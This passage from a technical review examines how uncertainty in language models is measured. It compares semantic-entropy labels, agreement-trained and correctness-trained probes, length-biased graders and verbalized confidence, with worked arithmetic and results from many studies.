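To estimate the error in entropies computed from ten samples, McCabe and colleagues compared them with more precise entropies computed from 100. Across five models, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, and from 1.64 to 2.04 on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with up to 15 reference answers per question. Their correction for unseen meanings reduced the BioASQ error to between 0.69 and 0.83. The pattern was less regular on a third dataset, where some questions had hundreds of acceptable answers, so the number of answers doesn't fully explain the error.

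The entropy label rises when the grouping model splits answers that mean the same and falls when it merges answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs of short answers that an entailment model had merged and found 8% of the merges clearly wrong. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that grouping was 94% accurate. Most of the errors came from wordy refusals that the entailment model had split into separate clusters. Those errors may improve the label, since correct grouping would give repeated admissions of ignorance an entropy of zero.

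These rates apply to short factual answers. Grouping by entailment performs much worse on code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), it put all the sampled programs into one cluster for more than 80% of Python and SQL prompts, and the resulting entropies predicted errors at close to chance. Grouping programs by what they do when run gave a much wider spread.

The number of possible answers would contaminate the label even if researchers could sample unlimited answers and group them perfectly. A model asked to name an African country might give a different correct answer each time. Its entropy would then be high even if it had no uncertainty about whether each answer was correct. By contrast, a yes-or-no question allows only two substantive answers, so a probe can predict low entropy from the form of the question.

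### What an agreement label leaves out

An agreement label records repeated errors, such as the orange uniforms, as certainty. The label is clearly deficient if the construct is the chance of error. If the construct is the model's own uncertainty, the label is deficient only if the model has some doubt that doesn't affect its choice of answer.

For error detection, the problem is likely to grow as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated errors that a model repeats across samples from errors that vary. In larger models, varying errors were much less frequent, while repeated errors were about as frequent or more so, and therefore made up a larger share of the total. All four types of detector in the study struggled to detect repeated errors.

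Deficient test labels can also make a better probe look worse, because a test on agreement labels would penalise a probe for every repeated error it flagged.

### How a shared nuisance inflates a result

A little algebra shows how much contamination can exaggerate a probe's validity. Let T be the construct and N a nuisance, such as the number of possible answers. Suppose that the label L and the probe's score S each depend on both:

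L = aT + bN + e

S = cT + dN + u

Here e and u are random errors. All the variables except the errors are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and T, N, e and u are independent of one another. The correlation between S and L is then the average of their product. Multiplying out the two lines gives one term in T², one in N² and several cross terms. T² and N² average 1 and the cross terms average 0, which leaves

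corr(S, L) = ac + bd

The same steps give corr(S, T) = c, which is the probe's validity. With a = b = 0.6, c = 0.3 and d = 0.7, the correlation with the label is 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60, of which 0.42 comes from the nuisance. A study would therefore report 0.60 for a probe whose validity is 0.30.

The label can also put two probes in the wrong order. In this table, probe 1 is the one just described, and probe 2 measures the construct well and ignores the nuisance:

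| | Validity (c) | Weight on nuisance (d) | Correlation with contaminated label (b = 0.6) | Correlation with merely noisy label (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Probe 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A researcher who picked the probe that best matched the contaminated label would choose probe 1. Random error in the label is less harmful because it shrinks both correlations by the same factor and keeps their order. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) similarly argues that an unreliable criterion in hiring leads to the same choice of tests as a reliable one, if there is enough data and both criteria measure the same kind of performance.

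More data doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. A 95% confidence interval around the 0.60 would run from about 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 questions, and from 0.59 to 0.61 with 10,000.

Testing on held-out questions doesn't reveal the contamination either if the same procedure produced their labels. A held-out test shows whether the probe has memorised chance errors in its training labels, since new questions have new values of e. But a and b stay the same, so relying on the nuisance raises the probe's score as much on the new questions as on the old ones.

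Training also encourages a probe to use the nuisance. If a probe could read T and N perfectly from the hidden states, it would predict the label best by weighting them in the ratio a to b, which here means equally. It would then correlate 0.85 with the label but only 0.71 with the construct. A probe may rely on the nuisance even more if the construct is harder to read than the nuisance, as with probe 1.

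### Answer length and automatic grading

Correctness labels can be contaminated too. The best-documented source of contamination is answer length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) found that length affects both uncertainty scores and automatic graders.

One common grader is ROUGE-L, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference. Its F1 version combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. With a pass mark of 0.3, the grader would reject the longer answer, although both are correct. Some uncertainty scores also penalise longer answers. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so at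 0.9 per token a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a six-token answer gets 0.53. Both measures are therefore lower for the longer answer because of its length, even though it is correct.

Santilli and colleagues worked out what such grading errors do to AUROC. Let p be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

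measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With p and q both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. As long as p + q is greater than 1, every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 and the ranking of methods stays the same. This case corresponds to the merely noisy label in the table.

The formula fails if the grader's mistakes are related to the method's score. If the grader tends to pass wrong answers that the method scores as confident, or fail right answers that the method scores as uncertain, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite pattern makes it too low. The size of the distortion varies between methods, so their ranking can change.

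To see whether this happens in practice, they tested eight uncertainty methods on four question sets, using answers from four models of about seven billion parameters. They asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence" and graded the answers with seven graders. Some compared words, as ROUGE-L does, and others compared numerical representations of meaning. The rest used a language model as a judge, either Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to compare each answer with the reference, or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree.

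Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Sequence probability, perplexity (which averages over tokens) and probes moved the most. Two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters, did about as well as real uncertainty methods under most word- and meaning-based graders, but came last when language models did the grading.

People also graded 450 of the answers, with four people judging each. Qwen and AlignScore agreed best with the human grades, and neither favoured short answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using language models as judges, after checking them against human grades for each new task. They tried a version of ROUGE-L that ignores the answer's length and measures only how much of the reference appears in it. This version agreed less well with the human grades, and a model could exploit it by listing several answers.

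*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. When Mistral-7B answered questions that people had typed into Google, semantic entropy ranked fourth of six methods under ROUGE-L and first under a GPT-4o-mini judge. Switching to the judge lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73 and that of perplexity from 0.85 to 0.58. Results for a Llama model changed much less, and on trivia questions perplexity did better under the judge than under ROUGE-L. To test the effect of length directly, the study also repeated the sentences in an answer four times, which added no information but raised a ROUGE-based AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96.

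A researcher could exploit this sensitivity to make a method look better. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) showed that choosing the grader most favourable to perplexity raised the share of tests in which it ranked among the top three methods from 12.5% to 44%. They also reached a similar formal result about random and systematic errors. They recommend averaging AUROC over several language-model judges and suggest using tasks such as mathematics or code, where a program can check answers exactly.

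Averaging across judges removes their individual quirks, but not a preference they all share. Contamination is a particular risk when one language model both grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, as Santilli and colleagues acknowledge. This is similar to a supervisor rating employees after seeing their test results.

### What the remedies leave unfixed

Independent human grading is the most direct check on a correctness label. If people's grades had a = 0.9 and b = 0, probe 1 would correlate 0.27 with them instead of 0.60. That gap would make the inflation obvious, but it would not repair a probe that had already learned from contaminated labels. Human graders can also pass on errors in the answer key. The raters in the length study were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so they would have marked a correct answer wrong if the reference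 was out of date. Human grading also cannot directly replace an agreement label, because a person cannot tell from an answer how uncertain the model was.

When the label is agreement among sampled answers, researchers can instead make a second label using a different procedure. This helps to the extent that different factors contaminate the two labels. Changing the sampling temperature and the grouping model would test whether a result depends on those choices, but both labels would still reflect the number of possible answers, and both would still count repeated errors as certainty.

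Different models often repeat different errors, so a second model provides a more independent check on the first. *Too Consistent to Detect* built a probe that also uses another model's hidden states, and it detected repeated errors considerably better. This improvement is useful for catching mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about the first model's uncertainty, because the second model's hidden states may encode the correct answer.

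The remaining option is to remove the nuisance statistically. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line that predicts an uncertainty score from the answer's length, then subtract the prediction from the score. They found that dividing by length isn't enough, because perplexity and average token entropy still tended to fall as answers got longer. In the algebraic example, subtracting dN from probe 1's score would lower its correlation with the label from 0.60 to 0.25 and raise its validity from 0.30 to 0.42.

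That calculation holds only if the nuisance is independent of the construct. If the two correlate at 0.6, correcting for the nuisance also removes 36% of the construct's variance, and even a perfect measure would then have a validity of only 0.80.

Length often carries real information about quality. Vashurin and colleagues found that length had little relation to quality in translations, but that accuracy on school mathematics problems fell as solutions got longer. For tasks where length and quality are related, they estimate that relation and add it back into the score. This requires quality grades for a training set, and if a length-biased grader supplies them, the correction will restore some of the bias it was meant to remove.

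Researchers can also compare answers of similar length, which avoids assuming that length has a linear effect. In *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems that combine several language models, length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Within four length bands, its AUROC was still 0.56 because answers in the same band differed in length. The study's own uncertainty measure kept an AUROC of 0.69 within the bands, and its lead over the best competitor shrank from 12 points to 8. In *U-Space* (2026), a stricter control reduced the AUROC of length from 0.69 to 0.52, close to chance, and several existing uncertainty measures also lost much of their apparent accuracy. A measure that remains predictive under such a control carries information besides length, but that information could reflect another, unmeasured nuisance variable.

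A measure that fails the test is harder to judge. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 after an adjustment for length. The count may have predicted correctness only because longer solutions contain more of these words. But an unsure model may also write more because it keeps checking its work, in which case the adjustment removed some of the uncertainty that the count was meant to measure. Adjusting for the model's confidence in its output is even more likely to do this, because that confidence is closer to the construct than length is.

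## Probes trained on answer agreement and tested against correctness

An agreement-trained probe can predict errors fairly well even if it detects nothing except agreement, because a model's answers often vary when it is wrong. Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 questions to a model, samples each one repeatedly, and sorts the questions by whether the answers agree and whether the model's main answer is correct. The counts in this table are invented:

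| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| Inconsistent | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

A probe that detects agreement perfectly and nothing else is right on 800 questions, an accuracy of 80%, if the researcher treats "consistent" as a prediction of "correct". Its AUROC is calculated over the 550 × 450 = 247,500 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe scores the correct answer higher in 500 × 300 = 150,000 pairs and gives both answers the same score in 500 × 150 + 50 × 300 = 90,000. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is 195,000/247,500, or 0.79.

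The accuracy and AUROC are respectable, but the probe misclassifies all 200 conflict cases, where agreement and correctness differ. A probe that detected correctness imperfectly could match both figures while classifying many of those cases correctly, so we can't distinguish the two probes from these figures alone.

The difference appears if the researcher computes a separate AUROC for each kind of error. Against the 300 inconsistent errors, the agreement detector reaches 0.955. Against the 150 consistent ones it reaches only 0.455, slightly worse than guessing, because those errors tie with 500 of the correct answers and outrank the other 50. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two. If s is the share of errors that are consistent, and the share of correct answers that are consistent doesn't change, then

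AUROC = 0.955 − 0.5s

Here s is one-third, which gives 0.79.

Real models show a similar split. *Too Consistent to Detect* called an error consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all matched the model's main answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. Probes trained on correctness labels scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different sets. The hidden states therefore carry some information about those errors that agreement between samples does not capture.

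### The semantic entropy probes of 2024

Kossen and colleagues introduced agreement-trained probes, which they called "semantic entropy probes". They used the models Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. The questions came from TriviaQA (general trivia), SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open (questions people had typed into Google).

The researchers computed each question's entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 1 and used the least-squares cut to label it "high" or "low". For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on whether the model's most likely answer was correct. Both kinds had 2,000 examples for answers of a few words and 1,000 for sentence-length answers. For the main comparisons, each probe used five adjacent layers, chosen because they worked well on familiar data.

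The agreement-trained probes predicted their own labels well. On short answers, their AUROC for distinguishing high from low entropy ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, layer and dataset. It was only slightly lower when the probes used the hidden state from before the model started answering.

One of the best results was probably inflated. For Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, the AUROC was very high even in the early layers. Kossen and colleagues concluded that this was likely because BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which a probe could recognise and score as low entropy.

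The probes also predicted errors, although they were trained without an answer key. On new questions from the dataset they were trained on, they did about as well as the correctness-trained probes. The average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of correctness training to 2.8 in favour of agreement training, where a point is 0.01. On datasets that neither kind of probe was trained on, the agreement-trained probes did better for every model, by 7.7 to 10.5 points for short answers. For sentence-length answers, the difference was 6.2 points with Llama-3-70B and 2.2 with Llama-2-70B. The agreement-trained probes still predicted errors less well than semantic entropy computed directly from samples.

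A comparison on newer models is less favourable to agreement labels. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained both kinds of probe on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. Both probes read the hidden state just before the answer. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

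| Question set | Semantic entropy from ten samples | Agreement-trained probe | Correctness-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The correctness-trained probe did better in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The training and test questions came from the same dataset in every case, so these results don't contradict the lead that Kossen and colleagues found on unseen tasks.

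Readers looking for further comparisons will need to check how each study trained its probes. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a method called "Semantic Entropy Probe" but trains it on answers labelled correct or hallucinated, so the method's scores there are evidence about probes trained on correctness.

### Adding a passage that contains the answer

If a probe has only learned to recognise topics or question formats, its score shouldn't change much when the model receives helpful information. Kossen and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, where each question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to find. They normally left these passages out. Adding them raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even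 though the probe was trained only on prompts without passages.

A measure of uncertainty should behave this way, so the result is evidence for the probe. The score is therefore unlikely to depend only on fixed features of the question, such as its topic or whether it asks for a yes-or-no answer.

But the passages made the answers more consistent and more accurate, presumably made the model less uncertain, and made the prompt much longer. A probe that detected any one of these changes could have produced the same fall. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would test for the effect of prompt length. Adding passages that state a wrong answer would separate agreement from correctness. If the model adopted the wrong answer, its samples would agree with one another, so a probe that detects disagreement should give a low score and one that detects error should give a high score.

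The starting accuracy of 26% in this test is also far below the 64.8% that Kossen and colleagues list for the same model on TriviaQA in their main short-answer experiments. The prompts or the marking probably differed, so the size of the change may not apply to the main experiments.

### Is uncertainty easier to read than correctness?

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. One is that semantic entropy, unlike correctness, is internal to the model. The model's weights and the prompt fix the probability of every possible answer, and so fix the entropy, apart from noise in the sampling and grouping. The hidden states are intermediate steps in computing those probabilities, so they must carry the relevant information in some form. An internal property should therefore be easier to read from the hidden states, and its signal should be more likely to stay the same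 across datasets.

To support this, they compared how well each kind of probe predicted its own labels on familiar data. The agreement-trained probes had clearly higher AUROCs for entropy than the correctness-trained probes had for correctness.

This is good evidence that entropy is easier to predict, but it doesn't show that this is because entropy originates inside the model. Entropy was apparently so predictable on BioASQ because some questions call for a yes or no, which is a property of the questions themselves. In another comparison, a baseline that used word counts matched agreement-trained probes. Contamination can make a label easier to predict if the contaminating factor is easy to read from the hidden states.

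The argument also does not show that variation in a model's answers is uncertainty. It would apply equally to the length of the answers, because the weights and the prompt determine that too, apart from sampling noise.

Their other explanation is that the correctness-trained probes are weak because they may learn features that predict errors only in their training set, such as a subject the model does badly on. Later studies support this explanation. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models to predict hallucinations. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across areas. Those trained on code scored about chance (0.507) in other areas.

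Training on more varied data can recover much of the performance that probes lose on new datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on correctness labels from TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained on several datasets together averaged 0.73 to 0.91 on a dataset left out of training for the five instruction-tuned models in that comparison. The three older GPT-2 models gained little.

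In the 2024 comparison, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe behind their reported averages on one dataset and tested it on the others, although the caption to one of their layer-by-layer figures describes training on every dataset except the test set. Correctness-trained probes seem to do worst when trained on a single dataset. A ten-point lead over them under that condition might shrink or disappear if both kinds of probe were trained on several datasets. The lead would still be useful to someone who has an answer key for only one dataset, or for none.

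### What better transfer can show

Even if the agreement-trained probe kept its lead after broader training, that would only show that it had found a signal that transfers better across subjects. Such a signal need not reflect what a particular model knows. For example, a probe might detect whether a question names an obscure person. Models tend to make more mistakes on such questions, and to vary their answers more, whether the subject is sport, medicine or history. This probe would probably transfer better than one that had learned that a particular model is good at geography. Yet it would give the same score to questions about two equally obscure people, even if the model knew all about one and nothing about the other.

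A probe can transfer well to new datasets without detecting truth. In the 1,000-question example, an agreement detector would keep its AUROC of 0.79 on every new dataset with the same proportions in the four cells, while still getting every conflict case wrong. To find out whether a probe detects more than agreement, a researcher has to look at its scores within the consistent group, where a pure agreement detector gives every answer the same score.

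Phillips and colleagues plotted scores that allow this check, though for the correctness-trained probe. When Qwen answered TriviaQA questions, semantic entropy was at or near zero for a large group of answers, some right and some wrong. The correctness-trained probe spread that group out and often gave the wrong answers higher risk scores, so it separated some answers that agreement could not. This probe read the hidden state before the answer, so it may have detected difficult questions rather than mistakes. Probes trained on correctness can also end up tracking the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right.

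*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) instead trained a probe on correctness, to predict whether any of six answers to a question was correct. Across three models, the probe matched or beat an entropy measure at that task. Entropy was better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. Entropy has an advantage there because confident errors are those on which a model's answers vary little. The results fit the view that agreement and correctness labels capture partly different information. Phillips and colleagues also found only moderate correlations, between 0.34 and 0.54, between semantic entropy and their correctness-trained probe on TriviaQA.

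Missing consistent errors limits how far a service can reduce its error rate by refusing questions. Suppose a service answers only when the agreement detector in the example classifies a question as consistent. It will answer 650 questions and get 150 wrong, an error rate of 23%. Making the detector stricter can't lower that rate, because all 650 have the same score. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. With entropy-based scores alone, they couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused nearly every question. Combining those scores with the correctness-trained probe lowered the limit.

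### Why misconceptions give a different result

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on correctness succeeded. This appears to contradict Kossen and colleagues. The paper gives no AUROC for the failed probes, so the size of the failure is unclear, but it analyses semantic entropy itself on TruthfulQA. With five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. One differing answer among five gives 0.50 nats when computed from counts, so the samples must have agreed closely for both kinds of answer. The AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.58, and results for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.60.

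The choice of questions can explain most of the difference. A model that has learned one of TruthfulQA's misconceptions will tend to repeat it. On ordinary trivia, a model that lacks a fact is more likely to guess, and its guesses vary.

The formula from the 1,000-question example shows how large this effect could be. A perfect agreement detector has an AUROC of 0.79 when one-third of the errors are consistent, but would have 0.955 − 0.375 = 0.58 if three-quarters were. The match with the TruthfulQA result is a coincidence, since real entropies take more than two values, but the example shows that the AUROC can drop from useful to nearly useless without any change to the model or the detector.

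*The Confidence Manifold* also found that the advantage of correctness-based measures depends on the dataset. It compared P(True) in Qwen2-7B with a measure of whether a hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or for wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48, against 0.93 for the hidden-state measure. On three ordinary datasets, both scored above 0.91 and were within about 0.03 of each other. The study did not report semantic entropy on those three datasets, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about agreement. Phillips and colleagues provide more direct evidence from TriviaQA, where they measured an average AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy.

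A difference in design may also have contributed. The correctness-trained probes in *The Confidence Manifold* read answers that the researchers supplied, one right and one wrong for each question. If the entropy-trained probes used the same pairs, both answers to a question would have had the same label, because semantic entropy is measured for the question rather than for each answer. Training would then not have taught the probes to separate the two answers, even on a dataset where entropy predicts errors well. Kossen and colleagues tested their probes on the model's own answers, one per question, so their probes could succeed by identifying questions the model was likely to get wrong.

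How well agreement predicts correctness depends on the model as well as the type of question. Phillips and colleagues found that, on the same TriviaQA questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B but 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. Even if agreement is a good label for one model, a researcher therefore can't assume it will be a good label for another model on the same dataset.

### How often agreement accompanies error

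How well agreement can work as a label depends largely on the share of errors that are consistent. Several audits have measured this share or something close to it. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 financial questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables.

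The researchers measured consistency across changes to the question, not just across repeated samples. Each question appeared in its original form and in three variants of a given type. There were ten types, including rewording, translation, reordered options and added irrelevant text. A consistency score of 1 meant that the model gave the same answer every time. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a score of 0.8 or more. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants.

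The high-consistency region contained 60% of the errors and 90% of all the answers. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, it would have contained about 90% of the errors too. Consistency was informative, since 5.8% of the answers in that region were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. But accepting only the consistent answers would have reduced the error rate by only a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. As a yes-or-no predictor of correctness, the 0.8 cut has an AUROC of 0.66.

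The share also varied by question set, from 48% for the easier analyst exam and 58% for the harder one to 83% for FinQA. A model that misreads a table or applies the wrong formula may make the same mistake each time, which could explain the high share for FinQA. Its free-form answers might otherwise be expected to vary more than multiple-choice ones.

Comparing two models doesn't remove all these errors. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which both models were consistently wrong, whereas independent failures would have produced about 45. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, however, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong.

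Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured agreement by repeated sampling, which is closer to how researchers make labels for probes. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family, using their own prompts and drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Ding later tested three Claude models on 48 of the questions with ten samples each, without control over the temperature. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. An error here means that the most common answer was wrong:

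| Model | Error rate on all questions | Error rate at 80% agreement or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48–49% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the error rate at high agreement was 43%. The ranges for GPT-4.1 mini come from three groups of participants.

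In all six rows of the table, the error rate was lower when agreement was high, but the size of the drop varied widely. The rate fell by nearly half for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but hardly at all for GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions whether or not it was right. A probe trained on GPT-4.1's agreement on these questions could reproduce the agreement labels perfectly and still predict errors poorly.

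Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding reordered the options in 48 questions. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across the orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. A model can thus agree with itself because it favours a position in the list, so agreement labels can also reflect position bias. Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look worse than they are.

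Smaller or narrower studies have found consistent errors outside exam questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further samples supported the original answer in four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors on TriviaQA, and in two of Claude Sonnet's eight. *HACK* (2025) covered only errors on questions the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of those errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reported a similar range and also found many correct answers with low certainty. Those correspond to the 50 inconsistent but correct answers in the example, which an agreement-trained probe would wrongly flag.

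The share of consistent errors can change even when the model's weights stay the same. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with an unlimited range of answers, reasoning cut the number of different answers to 43–65% of what it was without reasoning. Turning reasoning on may therefore change the agreement labels for the same questions, and an error that looked uncertain may then look certain.

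## Studies that compare probes, stated confidence and sampling on the same questions

The share of repeated errors differs so much between models and question sets that a probe from one study is hard to compare with sampling from another. A fairer comparison measures one model's confidence in several ways on the same questions. Ghosh and colleagues did this in October 2026 with verbalized confidence, probes and repeated sampling.

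The study used five Qwen2.5 models: instruction-tuned versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. Three of the six question sets tested recall, with PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and short, deliberately hard factual questions from SimpleQA. The other three tested reasoning, with arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, called cells, had 500 questions.

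The probes were agreement-trained. They read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether a question's semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, was above the cell's median. Before running the study, the researchers registered five hypotheses and a rule for judging each:

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Three ways of asking for confidence correlate at 0.60 or more | Falsified |
| Sampling is the best calibrated measure, then the probe, then verbalized confidence | Falsified |
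| Disagreements between measures depend on features of the question, in the same way across cells | Not supported |
| The base and instruction-tuned 7B models differ in how well their confidence measures match | Could not be tested |
| Probes start to work at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported |

The comparison with the base model failed because the model used only two of the five available confidence phrases, which left too little variation to analyse.

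### Three ways of asking for confidence

The first hypothesis concerned the number from 0 to 100, the five phrases and the choice to answer or pass. Rank correlation, which compares the order of the questions on two measures, was 0.126 between the number and the phrases, −0.069 between the number and the choice to answer, and 0.247 between the phrases and the choice to answer.

In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering gains p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above two-thirds. A model that was 90% sure should therefore always answer. The models stated 90% confidence or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on 26.8% of those questions.

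Some of the low correlation comes from this crowding at the top of the scale. If nearly every question gets a number in the nineties, the numbers can't rank the questions well, whatever the model's uncertainty. But crowding on the number scale can't explain the correlation of 0.247 between the phrases and the choice to answer.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) also reports that models cluster their confidence ratings on a few round numbers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. On the same questions, linear probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence was close to chance. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that chat models state higher confidence in an answer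 presented as their own than in an identical one that the prompt credits to the user. Who gave the answer doesn't affect whether it is right, so stated confidence must reflect more than how likely the answer is to be correct.

### How a correlation of 0.086 became 0.83

Verbalized confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the probe's score across all test questions. Ghosh and colleagues then calibrated each measure within each cell, using questions with known answers to convert raw scores into estimated chances of being correct. The correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells.

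An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly in one cell and 70% in another of the same size. After calibration, both measures average about 0.2 in the first cell and 0.7 in the second. Suppose also that scores vary within each cell with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the two measures are completely unrelated there. The cell averages lie 0.25 either side of the overall mean, so the variance between cells is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the variance within cells is 0.1² = 0.01. Only the differences between cells contribute to the covariance, so the correlation over both cells is

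0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.01) = 0.86

The measures correlate strongly overall, but within either cell, one score does not help predict the other. They agree overall because the researcher used the answer key to build each cell's difficulty into both measures.

The raw figure can also be misleading. If one model's stated confidence is usually higher than another's, pooling their answers can hide a real correlation within each model. A researcher therefore has to look within cells to find out whether a model's stated confidence is lower on the questions its probe flags. Within cells, the probe's scores agreed moderately with sampling in most cases, which is unsurprising because the probe's labels came from sampling.

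Pooling also affected whether question features seemed to explain the disagreements. Across all cells, questions with digits or several named entities were associated with particular kinds of disagreement, but no feature had a significant association within any single cell. The features therefore probably only indicated which question set a question came from.

### Calibration error and resolution

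The second hypothesis concerned expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If a model states 80% confidence on the ten questions in a bin and gets six right, that bin's gap is 0.20.

A score can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right. Score 1 gives every answer a 0.3 chance of being correct. Score 2 gives 0.6 to 50 answers, of which 25 are correct, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which five are correct:

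| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Score 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Score 1 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any answer from any other. The Brier score, where lower is better, takes account of this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. It splits into three parts:

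Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

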